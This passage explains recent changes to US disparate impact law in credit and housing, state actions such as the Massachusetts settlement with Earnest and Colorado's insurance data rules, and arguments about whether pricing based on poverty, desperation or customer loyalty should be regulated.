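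In May, two advocacy groups and two companies sued over the change. The companies help lenders find and reduce bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), so they have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may side with the CFPB because the credit statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims.

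The CFPB also decided in May 2026 that lenders to small businesses would not have to report their prices or their reasons for refusing applicants. Without those reports, regulators and researchers will find it harder to test the results of these lenders' models.

Housing law has changed less. In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete its three-step test for disparate impact and leave the question to the courts. Tenants and borrowers could still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised those claims in 2015. But they can expect less help from the government, because HUD said in September 2025 that it would prioritise intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Renters may have to bring their own cases, as Mary Louis did against SafeRent.

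### What the states are doing

Many states have their own disparate impact rules. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending and other areas (NFHA, 2026). New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. These rules also cover businesses open to the public, so they could apply to prices in ordinary shops.

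Massachusetts used its state law against Earnest, a student lender, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, so two graduates with the same income and credit history could get different scores because of how other students at their colleges had repaid. The state said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also said Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest denied wrongdoing, but the settlement required it to test its models. Because the case settled, the state did not have to prove in court that using the college default rate was unlawful.

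Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. This law, which is separate from the state's newer one on automated decisions, allows a price gap between groups if the gap is reasonably related to the insurer's costs. An insurer could therefore defend group B's $140 premium with claims records, but not the extra $30 it charged because group B's drivers compared few quotes.

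Life insurers in Colorado have had to document how they govern such data since 2023, and the state extended these duties to car and health insurers in 2025. A 2023 draft of the state's testing rules required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then investigate any racial gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates or 5% in premiums. Errors in these estimates can hide part of a real gap, as they did for small-business loans, so an insurer could pass the test with a gap above the limit.

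### Whether poverty, desperation or loyalty should count

Personal prices often depend on traits that anti-discrimination law rarely protects. A shop may charge a customer more because she is in a hurry, has no car to reach a rival, or has never switched to another shop. The law protects poor people only partly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, protects people who receive income from public assistance, but not people with low incomes in general.

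One argument for protecting these people is that they often can't avoid the higher price. A woman who needs a pram tomorrow can't wait for a better price, just as she can't change her age. Many of these people also belong to protected groups, so a rule against exploiting poverty might reduce racial gaps without requiring anyone to record race.

Adding poverty to the protected characteristics could hurt the poor. Anti-discrimination laws usually forbid favoring a group as well as disfavoring it, as when California's Supreme Court ruled that a car wash could not give women a discount. A similar rule for income would threaten college financial aid and cheaper fares for the unemployed. A legislature could instead ban only higher prices for the poor, though a firm could then raise its list price and give everyone else a discount.

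Desperation is harder to define, because almost anyone who pays a high price needs the product more than someone who refuses. Many US states handle the clearest cases with price-gouging laws, which limit price rises for essentials during an emergency. These laws apply to everyone in the area, so an investigator doesn't have to find out what the seller knew about a particular customer.

Charging loyal customers more is the easiest of the three to regulate. The UK's insurance rule compares their prices with new customers' prices, so regulators do not need to know why a customer stayed or whether she belongs to a protected group. A shop that shows every visitor a personal price has no standard new-customer price, so a similar rule would first have to require it to set one.
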